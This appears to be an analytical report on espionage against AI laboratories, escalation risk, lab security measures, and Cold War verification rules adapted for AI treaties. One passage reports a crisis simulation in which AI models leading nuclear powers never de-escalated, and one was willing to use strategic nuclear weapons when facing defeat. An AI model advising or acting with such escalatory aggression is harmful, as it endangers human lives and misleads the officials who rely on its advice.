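The records include only intrusions that someone discovered and made public. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* is much larger, with 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, but it also relies on public information. The missing cases could bias the results in either direction. A government may hide an intrusion because it doesn't want to respond, which would make victims look more aggressive than they are. It may also retaliate in secret, which would make victims look more restrained. A war is much harder to hide than a hacking operation, so the records are better evidence that intrusions rarely lead to war than that victims rarely hack back.

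States also choose their targets. If they have avoided the intrusions most likely to provoke a violent response, the incidents that did occur will make intrusion look safer than it is. A government that broke into an AI laboratory because it feared falling behind might be less selective.

The different kinds of study are not fully independent. Valeriano and Jensen worked on both the crisis simulation and the incident data, and Schneider worked on both surveys and war games. The agreement between the studies is reassuring because their methods differ, but a shared assumption about what counts as escalation could affect several results at once.

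### Why states have held back

In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Erica Lonergan (who earlier published as Erica Borghard) and Shawn Lonergan argue that the features of cyber operations that alarm theorists can also restrain governments. They argue that secrecy and deniability can give leaders time to calm down, because leaders may not have to respond publicly to an attack. Like Lindsay, the Lonergans add that leaders may not want to attack if doing so would lose them a source of intelligence.

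Healey and Jervis compare cyber capabilities in calm periods to a pressure-release valve, because the capabilities give leaders nonlethal ways to respond. In June 2019, for example, after Iran shot down an American drone, the United States responded with a limited cyber operation instead of airstrikes. The comparison explains why a state might choose to hack a rival, but it doesn't show that the rival will react calmly to finding a foothold in its networks.

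Another explanation is that most attacks have done little damage. According to War on the Rocks, skeptics accurately cite the limited impact of cyber capabilities as one reason cyber conflict has not yet become conventional war. This explanation would be weaker if sabotage could make a country lose its lead in a decisive technology.

The Lonergans make an exception for threats to nuclear command systems, which they think could cause inadvertent escalation under some conditions. The exception does not cover intrusions into an ordinary AI laboratory, but it might cover intrusions into one whose models helped a state detect or respond to a nuclear attack, because the intruder could threaten the state's deterrent without meaning to.

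### Exercises about AI rivals

No published exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked players to respond to an intruder in an AI laboratory. In the RAND exercises on the arrival of AGI, players who expected a decisive advantage for the first state to develop it favored more aggressive measures, but this result relates their choices to their beliefs about AI, not to the discovery of an intruder.

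A useful experiment would have every team discover the same intrusion and vary one detail at a time. Some teams might learn that the intruder could only read training logs, and others that it could stop the training run. The researchers could also vary how close the model was to completion and whether the discovery came during a military crisis. The results would show whether players treated spying as preparation for an attack, and which details affected that judgment.

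In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. None ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure, although they sometimes reduced the violence. Threats more often led to counter-escalation than to compliance. One model seemed passive in open-ended scenarios but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline.

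This evidence covers three models in one simulation and can't show how human officials would behave. It would matter if a government asked a similar model how to respond to an intrusion, because the model might recommend a harsher response than experienced officials would choose. A warning that the training run was about to finish might make its advice harsher still.

### Whether AI would break the pattern

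The main reason to expect less restraint over AI is that leaders may see much more at stake. None of the recorded incidents appears to have threatened a major power with a lasting loss of its position. Suppose none of the 433 incidents in the Maness dataset led to war. If all of them were comparable to the next incident, the risk of that incident leading to war would probably be below 0.7%, because a higher risk would have produced at least one war in the dataset more than 95% of the time. If only ten were comparable to an intrusion at a decisive AI project, the same method could rule out only a risk above about 26%. If none were comparable, it could not rule out any level of risk.

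Still, officials who find a foothold may not think the stakes are that high. They would have to believe that the project was decisive, that the intruder could ruin it, and that evicting the intruder would not be enough. Any of these beliefs could be wrong or disputed within the government. Even in the nuclear game, where national survival was at stake, the teams that faced an intruder but had no access of their own used no nuclear weapons.

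Secrecy gives governments time to decide how to respond to an intrusion, but short warning could take that time away. A government that expected a training run to finish within days might act before investigators had established what the intruder could do. The nuclear game offers some support for this concern, since teams used their access much more often when an invasion was under way and a nuclear attack seemed possible. Those teams were playing the intruder, however. The victim of an intrusion at an AI laboratory could often pause the run while it investigated, although this would be harder for a government that thought a rival was about to finish first.

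Private ownership could reduce the danger in calm periods, because a company may keep an intrusion from its government, as OpenAI did in 2023. But the company may later have to tell officials about the intrusion and a ruined training run at the same time. The officials would then have only a few days to judge months of activity, with no earlier chance to question the rival government or watch the intruder.

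## How AI laboratories are closing themselves off against foreign spies

In 2023, a hacker copied material from OpenAI's staff forum, and the company told neither the public nor the FBI. In September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. This discovery became public much faster than the hack. Within two weeks, federal agents had arrested one of the company's engineers, and the heads of US intelligence and the FBI had linked the case to national security.

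### The recorder in the conference room

According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the engineer joined the company in July 2025 and was not authorized to attend meetings in that room. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, technical progress, product plans and dealings with governments, which is much of what a rival state would want to know about a laboratory.

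ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) describes the court filings. Prosecutors said the engineer was in "frequent communication" with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture. They also said a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers replied that he had booked the family's trip, for paternity leave, more than two weeks before he allegedly installed the bug. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview the following month. Prosecutors have not said what he wanted to do with the recordings.

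OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said its design helped it evade detection. In *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage*, Leavy (2026) identified it as a $14 Chinese-made circuit board. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a cheap board can run advanced software, but neither shows who wanted the recordings. In *Espionage Comes For AI*, Bhutia (2026) notes that the engineer's Saudi connections do not prove he worked for a government. Bhutia also reports that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, claimed to be 90% certain that China has spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but gives no evidence for the figure.

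A recorder cannot alter a training run, so this one was clearly not meant for sabotage. It still gave American officials a reason to want tighter security, and any security measures that OpenAI adds because of a Saudi case will also protect it against Chinese spies.

### What American companies have done

Some of the tighter security predates the recorder. In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security. Its board already included Paul Nakasone, a general who had led both the NSA and Cyber Command. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council the same year, whose members included former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, who had twice been deputy director of the CIA.

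*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* investigation into the labs' security measures. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces." Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta's superintelligence group works in a Menlo Park building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans, so outsiders cannot check every detail.

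In a securities filing before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic said that people using false identities had already applied for jobs there, and that foreign states or competitors could pressure employees after they join. Companies list many remote risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic reported the false applications as something that had already happened.

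Most of these measures restrict people, because employees can memorize some secrets. To protect its ideas, a company has to control who talks to whom. Model weights are too large to memorize, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes, so a company can protect them mainly by controlling its machines and cables.

### What the Chinese government has done

In China, the government itself restricts foreign travel by AI researchers, including those at private companies. According to a Bloomberg report of September 28, 2026, summarized by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, the authorities had limited foreign travel since the start of the year by leading AI specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. They had now begun telling some executives in AI and chipmaking that their spouses and children also needed permission to go abroad, even for a short trip. Bloomberg's sources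 expected the restrictions to cover more people.

Two weeks earlier, the government had announced wider travel restrictions. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that they included exit bans on citizens whom the authorities considered a danger to the country's industry or technology.

Officials in Beijing seem to fear losing people and companies at least as much as they fear hackers. According to Bloomberg, their concern grew after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal the government then forced Meta to undo. China's internet regulator was also investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had accused both companies of copying Claude through fraudulent accounts, so Chinese officials can see a leak in the same kind of traffic that Anthropic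 sees as theft.

### Whether this is securitization

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization, which holds that a matter becomes a security issue when someone successfully presents it as a threat to survival, however large the danger really is. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), which applies the theory to AI, describes how a political leader names a threat to something people want to protect, such as the nation, and says it is too urgent for normal procedures. If the public or the legislature accepts this, the government can take emergency measures that people would otherwise resist.

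American officials have declared a threat. In the press release about the recorder, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said the case showed why winning the "global super intelligence race" was a national security matter. FBI director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. Both made these statements to the public before anyone had shown that a foreign state was behind the recorder.

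The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has used calmer language and does not seem to be trying to justify emergency powers. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, the forum's head, Meserole (2026), said that hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using advanced AI, and that foreign rivals were copying American models through distillation. But he also said that cyber risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate," and that recent models had followed a long-standing trend and did not demand new security practices.

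It is harder to establish whether the audience has accepted the threat. *High vs. Low AGI* argues that people rarely resist abstract claims about AGI because they have no experience that contradicts them. The paper cites visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a sign of success. These limits show that officials accepted the argument, but they are weaker evidence that the public did.

The United States has taken few exceptional measures. Prosecutors charged the OpenAI engineer under an ordinary eavesdropping law that carries a maximum sentence of five years. In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the country ahead in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes it as a team of four,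 led by Clayton, that coordinates the government's work on AI. Putting Clayton, the intelligence chief, in charge treats AI as a security matter. Yet days earlier, the administration had decided to let AI companies regulate themselves, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

China's measures fit the theory better, since they include requiring an executive's children to get permission for a holiday abroad, which few governments do. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, argues that governments describe AI threats in similar terms but act on them through very different institutions. It adds that the theory explains how AI came onto the security agenda but offers little insight into what officials then do.

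The Paris School, a later branch of the theory, fits American laboratories more closely. Its scholars study how security professionals turn an issue into a security matter through routine work such as vetting and surveillance, without a dramatic declaration. A former intelligence officer who decides which employees may enter a building does this kind of work.

Rivals could dangerously misread officials' use of the term "super intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that this is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. An analyst in Beijing who didn't know this could take Clayton's remark as confirmation that Washington was racing to build the vastly superhuman AI that MAIM's proponents expect rivals to sabotage.

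### The case for tighter security

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for locking down the laboratories in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He argued that they guarded their secrets little better than ordinary startups. He warned that if China stole their methods or model weights, the United States would lose its lead, and with it the time to slow down and make dangerous systems safe. He wanted data centers cut off from outside networks and researchers working in rooms built for classified material. He also recognized that these measures would slow research, so a laboratory that adopted them alone would fall behind its competitors.

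Gladstone AI took up the argument in a 2025 report that it said had circulated inside the White House. Gladstone had heard of one theft of intellectual property from an American AI data center and one failed attack that could have shut another down for months, Perrigo reports. Its strongest argument was that companies cannot easily add protection against a foreign state to a finished building, so dozens of new data centers could turn out to be useless for the most sensitive work.

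IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, argues that AI companies may not improve their security enough on their own. A breach can harm national security and other firms, but the company that suffers it bears only part of the harm, so it spends too little on prevention. The institute proposes a security standard for AI data centers that would start with current good practice and tighten in phases until the centers could withstand attacks by the most capable states. It also wants AI companies to share information about incidents and near misses with governments. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

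The laboratories also have more to protect than they did in 2024. Mehta reports that, according to US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic have both developed software that can break some of the encryption standards protecting banks, communications and national security information. A foreign intelligence service would want that software both to use in its own operations and to find out which of its government's secrets were exposed. The second motive is defensive in Buchanan's original sense.

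### What tighter security costs

Tighter security would probably slow research. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. An engineer who cannot see another team's results may repeat its failed experiments. There seem to be no published measurements of the delay, so a company can't easily tell whether a given security measure is worth having.

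Foreign-born employees would bear much of the burden of vetting, and because spies are rare, most of the people flagged would probably be innocent. Suppose that a laboratory with 5,000 employees has five spies, and that its vetting flags 80% of spies and 2% of everyone else. It would flag four spies and about 100 innocent people. If investigators treat relatives or bank accounts abroad as warning signs, many of those 100 will be immigrants. The vetting may also miss an American who spies because they need money.

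Suspicion can drive away the people a country most wants to keep. Bloomberg suggested that China's travel limits might force ambitious specialists to choose early in their careers between staying in the country and leaving. An immigrant researcher in San Francisco who expects constant investigation may likewise decide to take a job elsewhere, possibly with a rival.

Secrecy can also keep out people who check whether AI is safe. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed under the White House accord to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Auditors have to see unreleased models and internal tests, which a security department wants to hide. Vetted auditors working on site could meet both needs, but the public would have to trust findings it could not examine. A company could also use a real spying threat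 as an excuse to hide an embarrassing test result.

The remaining drawback is political. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with AI companies. That would help defenders, but it would favor the few firms that can afford cleared staff and guarded buildings over universities and small developers. A small group of executives and intelligence officials, some of whom would have worked in both industry and government, would then know what the most advanced models could do. If they exaggerated a foreign threat, few outsiders would know enough to contradict them.

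### How secrecy could increase suspicion

Tighter security may also make rivals more suspicious. When a laboratory that fears intruders hides its work, its rival learns less and either spies harder or assumes the worst. The laboratory then discovers more spying and hides more of its work. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others.

Governments and companies have responded to fear with secrecy. China extended its travel limits after the Manus deal alarmed officials, and American laboratories describe their new measures as protection against foreign states. But commerce is also part of the explanation. Meta would have reasons to keep visitors away from its superintelligence group even if there were no foreign spies, because competitors and journalists also want to know what it is building.

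It is less certain whether this secrecy has kept anyone from tracking rival laboratories. A researcher who cannot leave China cannot talk with foreign colleagues or meet a foreign recruiter at a conference abroad. But satellite images still show data centers, and released models still reveal a good deal. DeepSeek's models surprised Washington even though the signs of its ambition were public. No published evidence shows that the new measures have made either government's estimates worse.

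There is a precedent for a rival assuming the worst when research becomes secret. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. But Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, so historians cannot credit the program to his letter alone.

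How alarming silence is depends on how common it is. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a foreign laboratory is close to a breakthrough. Suppose too that 90% of laboratories in that position would suddenly stop sharing their work, compared with 30% of others. If the laboratory goes quiet, the probability becomes:

P(breakthrough | silence) = (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 43%

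If fear of spies has made 80% of ordinary laboratories quiet, a laboratory's silence raises the probability of a breakthrough only to 22%. A security standard that every company adopts on a published schedule should therefore alarm a rival less than one laboratory going quiet without explanation. But widespread secrecy would also make a real breakthrough harder to notice.

Suspicion can also spread to events that have nothing to do with secrecy. Many data center components come mainly from China, and buyers already wait years for some of them. Gladstone's report predicted that the waits would lengthen "mysteriously" and that this would be a sign of China diverting parts to its own facilities. An ordinary shortage would also lengthen the waits, so officials who accept the prediction will treat ordinary delays in parts such as transformers as evidence that China is racing to develop AI.

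The last step, in which a rival that can no longer see a laboratory's work spies harder, is mostly conjecture for AI. US lawmakers have proposed more monitoring of Chinese progress, but they were responding to that progress and to China's ambitions rather than to greater secrecy. No publicly known intrusion resulted from a laboratory's decision to close itself off.

The cycle of spying and secrecy may fade even if every step in it is real. Suppose that a state adds ten spying operations, the laboratory hides more, and the state adds five to make up for what it can no longer see. If each later round is half the size of the one before, the total approaches 20 extra operations. If each round is 80% of the one before, the total approaches 50, and at 100% or more it grows without limit. Nobody has measured this ratio. Better defenses could raise it, because they make the rival more eager to look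 inside, or lower it, because they make each attempt less likely to succeed.

### Whether strong security would remove the temptation

If laboratories were very hard to break into, governments might give up trying. Defenders would then find fewer footholds, officials would have less reason to fear the ones they did find, and no foreign intelligence service would have access that it might feel pressure to use before losing it.

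No laboratory is close to this level of security. According to the December 2026 ratings, OpenAI and Anthropic can at best resist criminals, and IAPS concedes that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. The transition from weak to strong security could also be the most dangerous period. If a company announced that it would rebuild its network in six months, any hidden saboteurs would know how long they had to act.

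MAIM's proponents object instead that a rival could see the hardening itself as an escalation. A rival that could no longer slow a project quietly might consider missile strikes, or it might give up and accept the risk. Its choice would depend largely on how dangerous it thought the project was, which is harder to judge when the laboratory is closed to its spies.

These two positions conflict less if a laboratory protects different things to different degrees. Limits on how fast data can leave a building make weights harder to steal, but they don't prevent the company from disclosing the size of a training run or letting inspectors see test results. Closed offices, staff surveillance and travel bans protect ideas, but they also hide how far the work has come. The most visible measures so far have been of this more secretive kind, while the weights remain poorly protected against the most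 capable states. Foreign governments therefore have more reason to spy on the laboratories, and they can probably still do it successfully.

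## Cold War rules against interfering with surveillance, and what they offer for AI

A government that can't learn about a rival's weapons openly may spy on the rival instead, as the United States did long before computer networks existed. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the superpowers let each other's aircraft photograph their nuclear sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused, and the next year the CIA began flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission. By 1972, the two countries had promised not to interfere with each other's satellites when they were checking compliance with an arms treaty. Several proposals for AI agreements now rely on the same kind of monitoring.

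### From the U-2 to the reconnaissance satellite

The Soviet military tracked the U-2s on radar but could not at first shoot down planes flying at 70,000 feet. According to the U.S. State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*, Moscow kept quiet because it had no proof of who was responsible and a complaint would have exposed its weakness. On May 1, 1960, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2. American officials claimed that a weather plane had strayed off course, until Khrushchev revealed that the pilot was alive. Eisenhower then admitted that he had known of the flights and defended them as necessary. If Khrushchev had ignored this, he would have seemed to accept an American right to spy, so he demanded an apology. When Eisenhower refused, Khrushchev abandoned a Paris summit meant to discuss Germany and arms control.

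For nearly four years, the Soviet government had put up with intrusions it could detect, and the crisis came only when they became public. The U-2 also raised the same doubt about intent as a foothold in a network, because a plane that deep in Soviet airspace could have carried a bomb. In his *Summit Conference Statement* (1960), Khrushchev called the flight's purpose aggressive, although the plane carried cameras.

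Satellites were about to replace such flights. *General de Gaulle In Action* (1974), an eyewitness account of the summit by the American officer Vernon Walters, describes how the French president interrupted Khrushchev's denunciation of the U-2 to point out that a new Soviet satellite had crossed France 18 times the day before without his permission. Khrushchev swore that it was not photographing France, but he did not apologize for the crossings.

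Moscow spent the next few years trying to outlaw spying from orbit. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (1962) includes a Soviet draft declaration that called such spying "incompatible with the objectives of mankind." A companion agreement would have required states to return fallen spacecraft to their owners, except those carrying spying equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space* summarizes the legal arguments, which were typical of a security dilemma. The United States claimed a right to know about preparations for war in a closed society. The Soviet Union replied that it would never start a war, so a system for watching it could only be meant for an attack.

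The Soviet Union then began flying photographic satellites of its own, and the space declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1963 neither banned nor approved them. Harris warned in *Breakout*, a RAND draft from about 1976, that Moscow had never given up its distinction between lawful "observation" and unlawful "espionage," and could use it to justify disabling American satellites. Both countries tolerated the satellites without agreeing that all their uses were legal.

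### What Article XII protected

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, gave this tolerance a legal form. It originally allowed each country two missile defense sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each. Under Article XII, each country would check on the other with "national technical means of verification," or surveillance tools under its own control, though the text does not mention satellites. Neither country would interfere with the other's tools or use "deliberate concealment measures" to defeat them.

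The protection applied only to tools used in line with international law, so Moscow could still distinguish observation from espionage. Neither country had to change its current construction practices, so factories could keep roofs that hid their work from satellites. The article also protected surveillance only when it was used to verify compliance with the treaty. Harris pointed out that a satellite had almost no legal protection while gathering other intelligence, such as targets for an attack.

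Article XIII of the 1972 ABM Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission, where the United States and the Soviet Union could raise ambiguous events and cases of unintended interference. A government that suspected cheating could therefore ask for an explanation there before it acted.

### The dispute over encrypted missile tests

The ABM Treaty did not define deliberate concealment, and this soon mattered for missile tests. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements called telemetry to engineers on the ground. American listening posts also recorded these signals, which analysts used to estimate the missile's size and accuracy. Encrypting military signals is an ordinary precaution, but it also hid evidence the United States used to check Soviet compliance. According to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, American officials had already complained to the commission under SALT I,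 the 1972 agreements on strategic arms, about encrypted tests.

The dispute grew during talks on a successor, SALT II. According to *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978), Cyrus Vance told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at a December meeting that encrypting telemetry as in a July 29 test would impede verification even under the Soviet wording of the treaty. Gromyko did not contradict him. But two days before the meeting, the Soviet Union had encrypted telemetry from another test. The New York Times' *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (1979) reported that the United States told the Soviet Union this was an example of what the new treaty would ban.

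*SALT II* (1979) allowed encryption except when it "impedes verification of compliance," but did not list the measurements that had to stay readable. Edward Rowny, who represented the American Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks, called this a "Catch 22" in *Engineer Memoirs*. He recalled that Soviet negotiators promised not to encrypt information about anything the treaty covered, but then kept the things the Americans cared about out of the treaty.

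A list would have been hard to write without revealing secrets. Gertz (1985), in *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts*, describes a later exchange in the commission in which a Soviet official asked the Americans which information they could not pick up. They refused to answer because doing so would have revealed the limits of their listening equipment. A state that wants its rival to leave certain signals readable may have to disclose which signals it can read.

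The Soviet Union continued to encrypt its missile test data. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, written by critics of Soviet conduct, puts the encrypted share at more than 90% for a new missile, the SS-25. President Reagan told Congress in 1984 that the practice violated SALT II, and he repeated the finding in a message the following year (Reagan Library, 1985). A Soviet official denied hiding anything and said neither country was strictly bound by a treaty the United States had never ratified. Reagan abandoned SALT II in 1986 and cited encryption as one of his reasons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

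In 1979, The New York Times reported that some American officials accused the CIA's director of exaggerating the importance of the missing data. The treaty prohibited encryption only when it impeded verification, but gave nobody the authority to decide when it did.

### The rule in later treaties

START I, which the superpowers signed in 1991, largely settled the argument. It banned nearly all encryption of telemetry and required each country to give the other recordings of its test data. It also let inspectors visit missile bases. New START, signed in 2010, kept the rules against interference and concealment. It did not limit most of the missile characteristics that telemetry revealed, so the negotiators needed telemetry less, and the two countries exchanged data on at most five launches each per year.

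These protections lasted only as long as the treaties that contained them. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, calls New START the last binding transparency framework for American and Russian strategic nuclear forces. Two 1970s treaties on underground nuclear explosions contain similar clauses, but they protect only the monitoring of those explosions.

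Custom is now the main protection for American and Russian reconnaissance satellites, as it was in the 1960s. China was not a party to any of these treaties, so the United States and China have no rule of this kind to extend to AI.

### Why the rule worked, and how far AI fits it

A reconnaissance satellite could photograph a missile silo from hundreds of kilometers away, but it could not damage the missile. The photographs helped the side that took them aim its own weapons, so the surveillance was not harmless. But a commander who noticed the satellite did not have to wonder whether it was about to disable the missile, whereas a laboratory that finds an intruder in its training controls has to consider the possibility of sabotage.

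The treaties also mostly covered things that analysts could count, such as launchers and bombers. Harris observed that a limit on the number of launchers was easier to check than one on the type of warhead, and that negotiators were tempted to limit what they could verify instead of what mattered most. SALT II partly addressed this problem with counting rules. For example, if one bomber carried ballistic missiles with several independently aimed warheads, the treaty counted every bomber of that type as equipped for them. It also required some aircraft to have visible differences that showed which missions they could perform.

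AI has some of the same advantages. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that frontier models depend on huge, expensive data centers and that regulators could focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three firms, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive nuclear goods that supplier states control. Belfield accepts that the comparison would weaken if developers learned to train models with much less computing power or to spread a training run across many sites.

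| Method | Leaves the target untouched | Cannot be turned against it | Shows something countable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image of a missile silo | Yes | Yes, though it helps with aiming | Yes, the launchers |
| Satellite image of a data center | Yes | Yes, though it helps with aiming | Partly: buildings and cooling units, but not chips |
| Power reading taken off the site | Yes | Yes, though it can reveal what to attack | Partly: total consumption, but not what it is for |
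| Standing access in the laboratory's network | No | No | No, only the laboratory's own records |

An intruder might find a list of chips in a laboratory's network, but unlike a photograph of a silo, the list isn't independent evidence, because the laboratory wrote it and could have falsified it. Power readings lose their advantages if a government gets them by hacking the electricity company, because the company would find a foothold much like the ones Volt Typhoon left.

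### What outside observation misses

Satellites and power readings mainly reveal the scale of a laboratory's computing, and even that is hard to establish if a state is hiding it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and developers may be able to spread computing across many small, linked sites. It adds that power use would probably be a poor guide to what the chips are doing if a well-equipped state wanted to mislead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six main layers of verification and treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to them.

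One of those six layers is national intelligence, which includes human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations. According to the paper, a state may be able to gather such intelligence alone, but this is more adversarial than the other layers and harder for third parties to check. National intelligence is also much broader than the surveillance that made Article XII acceptable. If an AI treaty protected "national technical means" without defining them, a government caught hacking a laboratory could claim that it was verifying compliance.

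### Measures that could replace intrusion

States could learn more with the laboratory's consent. Inspectors could start by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes chips that report their location by answering signals from servers around the world. The time each answer takes limits how far away the chip can be. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location, so the chips would need better protection against tampering.

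Once inspectors know how many chips there are, they can try to account for how the chips spend their time. Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, which could do 216 million chip-hours of work in 90 days, and a forbidden training run would take 10 million. Inspectors would have to account for more than 95% of the total to rule out such a run. If ten data centers of that size could work together, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5% of their combined total. Belfield describes one way to check that chips are idle, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to chips at random. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing.

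An agreement could also make some data centers unsuitable for training. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange updates, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. The agreement could therefore allow fast connections within small groups of, say, 128 chips, but only slow ones between groups. If the groups had to exchange 2 terabytes at each training step, a link carrying one gigabit a second would need almost four and a half hours per step, but it could send a 1,000-word answer in less than a thousandth of a second. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code, much as analysts checked SALT II's bombers for visible differences. But if developers found training methods that exchange far less data, the limits would have to be tighter.

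A rival could test an unreleased model's abilities inside protected hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, seeing the results but not the weights. Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers could reveal how much research AI is doing, and states could set these up without new technology. How well these measures worked would depend on how many employees knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

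Together, these measures could provide much of the information that foreign intelligence services now have reason to break in for, but most are not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that the vast majority needed years of research, and present-day chips may not be secure enough to protect a model from a determined state during testing.

### An illustrative clause for AI

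The following illustrative clause is modeled on Article XII. It assumes that the United States and China have already agreed to limit large training runs.

1. To check compliance with this agreement, each party may observe the other's AI data centers from space, and by other means that involve no entry into the other's territory or computer networks.
2. Neither party shall interfere with this observation or deliberately conceal the location, size or total power consumption of any AI data center that uses more than 50 megawatts.
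3. Neither party has to reveal model weights, source code, training data or research methods, or to stop encrypting its communications.
4. This clause does not protect entry into a computer network, whatever the purpose.
5. A joint commission shall consider ambiguous events, including unintended interference.

The clause would permit satellite photographs, heat measurements from orbit and the study of published electricity data. It would forbid either country from blinding the other's satellites with lasers or disguising a large data center as a warehouse. It would not protect a drone flown over the building, the modern equivalent of a U-2 flight, or a sensor planted inside by an agent.

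Paragraph 4 would stop a government from passing off a foothold as treaty monitoring, but forbidding the foothold itself would take a separate agreement on hacking. The clause might even make each remaining foothold more alarming. Suppose that 90 of every 100 intruders are only watching and ten are preparing an attack. If lawful observation persuaded half of the watchers to leave, there would be fewer intruders, but the chance that any given one was preparing an attack would rise from 10% to 18%.

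The telemetry dispute could also return in a new form. Operators can install batteries to smooth the jumps in power use that AI training causes, but this would also hide a pattern that might help outsiders recognize a training run. The illustrative clause allows this, because it protects only readings of total consumption. A stricter version would have to specify which patterns operators must leave visible, and each government would then learn something about what the other could measure.

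Other gaps come from differences between data centers and missiles. SALT II banned shelters over missile silos if they impeded verification, but every data center needs a roof. A developer could link several 40-megawatt sites and keep each one below the threshold. Private companies own most of the buildings, so each government would need domestic laws to make the companies comply. And if the two countries never agreed on a limit for training runs, the clause would protect nothing, because there would be no compliance to verify.

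### Whether accepting surveillance means accepting theft

AI companies could object that a state that accepts foreign surveillance of its laboratories makes theft easier to excuse. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) explains that better monitoring technology does not always make arms control easier, because states have to weigh the benefits of the information it provides against the harm. That harm could be unusually large for AI, where a leak of the weights gives away the model.

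The objection is weak against satellites, which cannot copy a model, but it becomes stronger as monitoring moves indoors. A power sensor beside the chips might reveal something about a model's design, and an inspector who saw the code could remember a new training method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification could expose sensitive information. It suggests that both sides vet the monitoring devices and that monitoring apply only to very large-scale computing. These precautions would reduce the risk, but the country with the better models would still have more to lose from a leak and might reasonably refuse monitoring.

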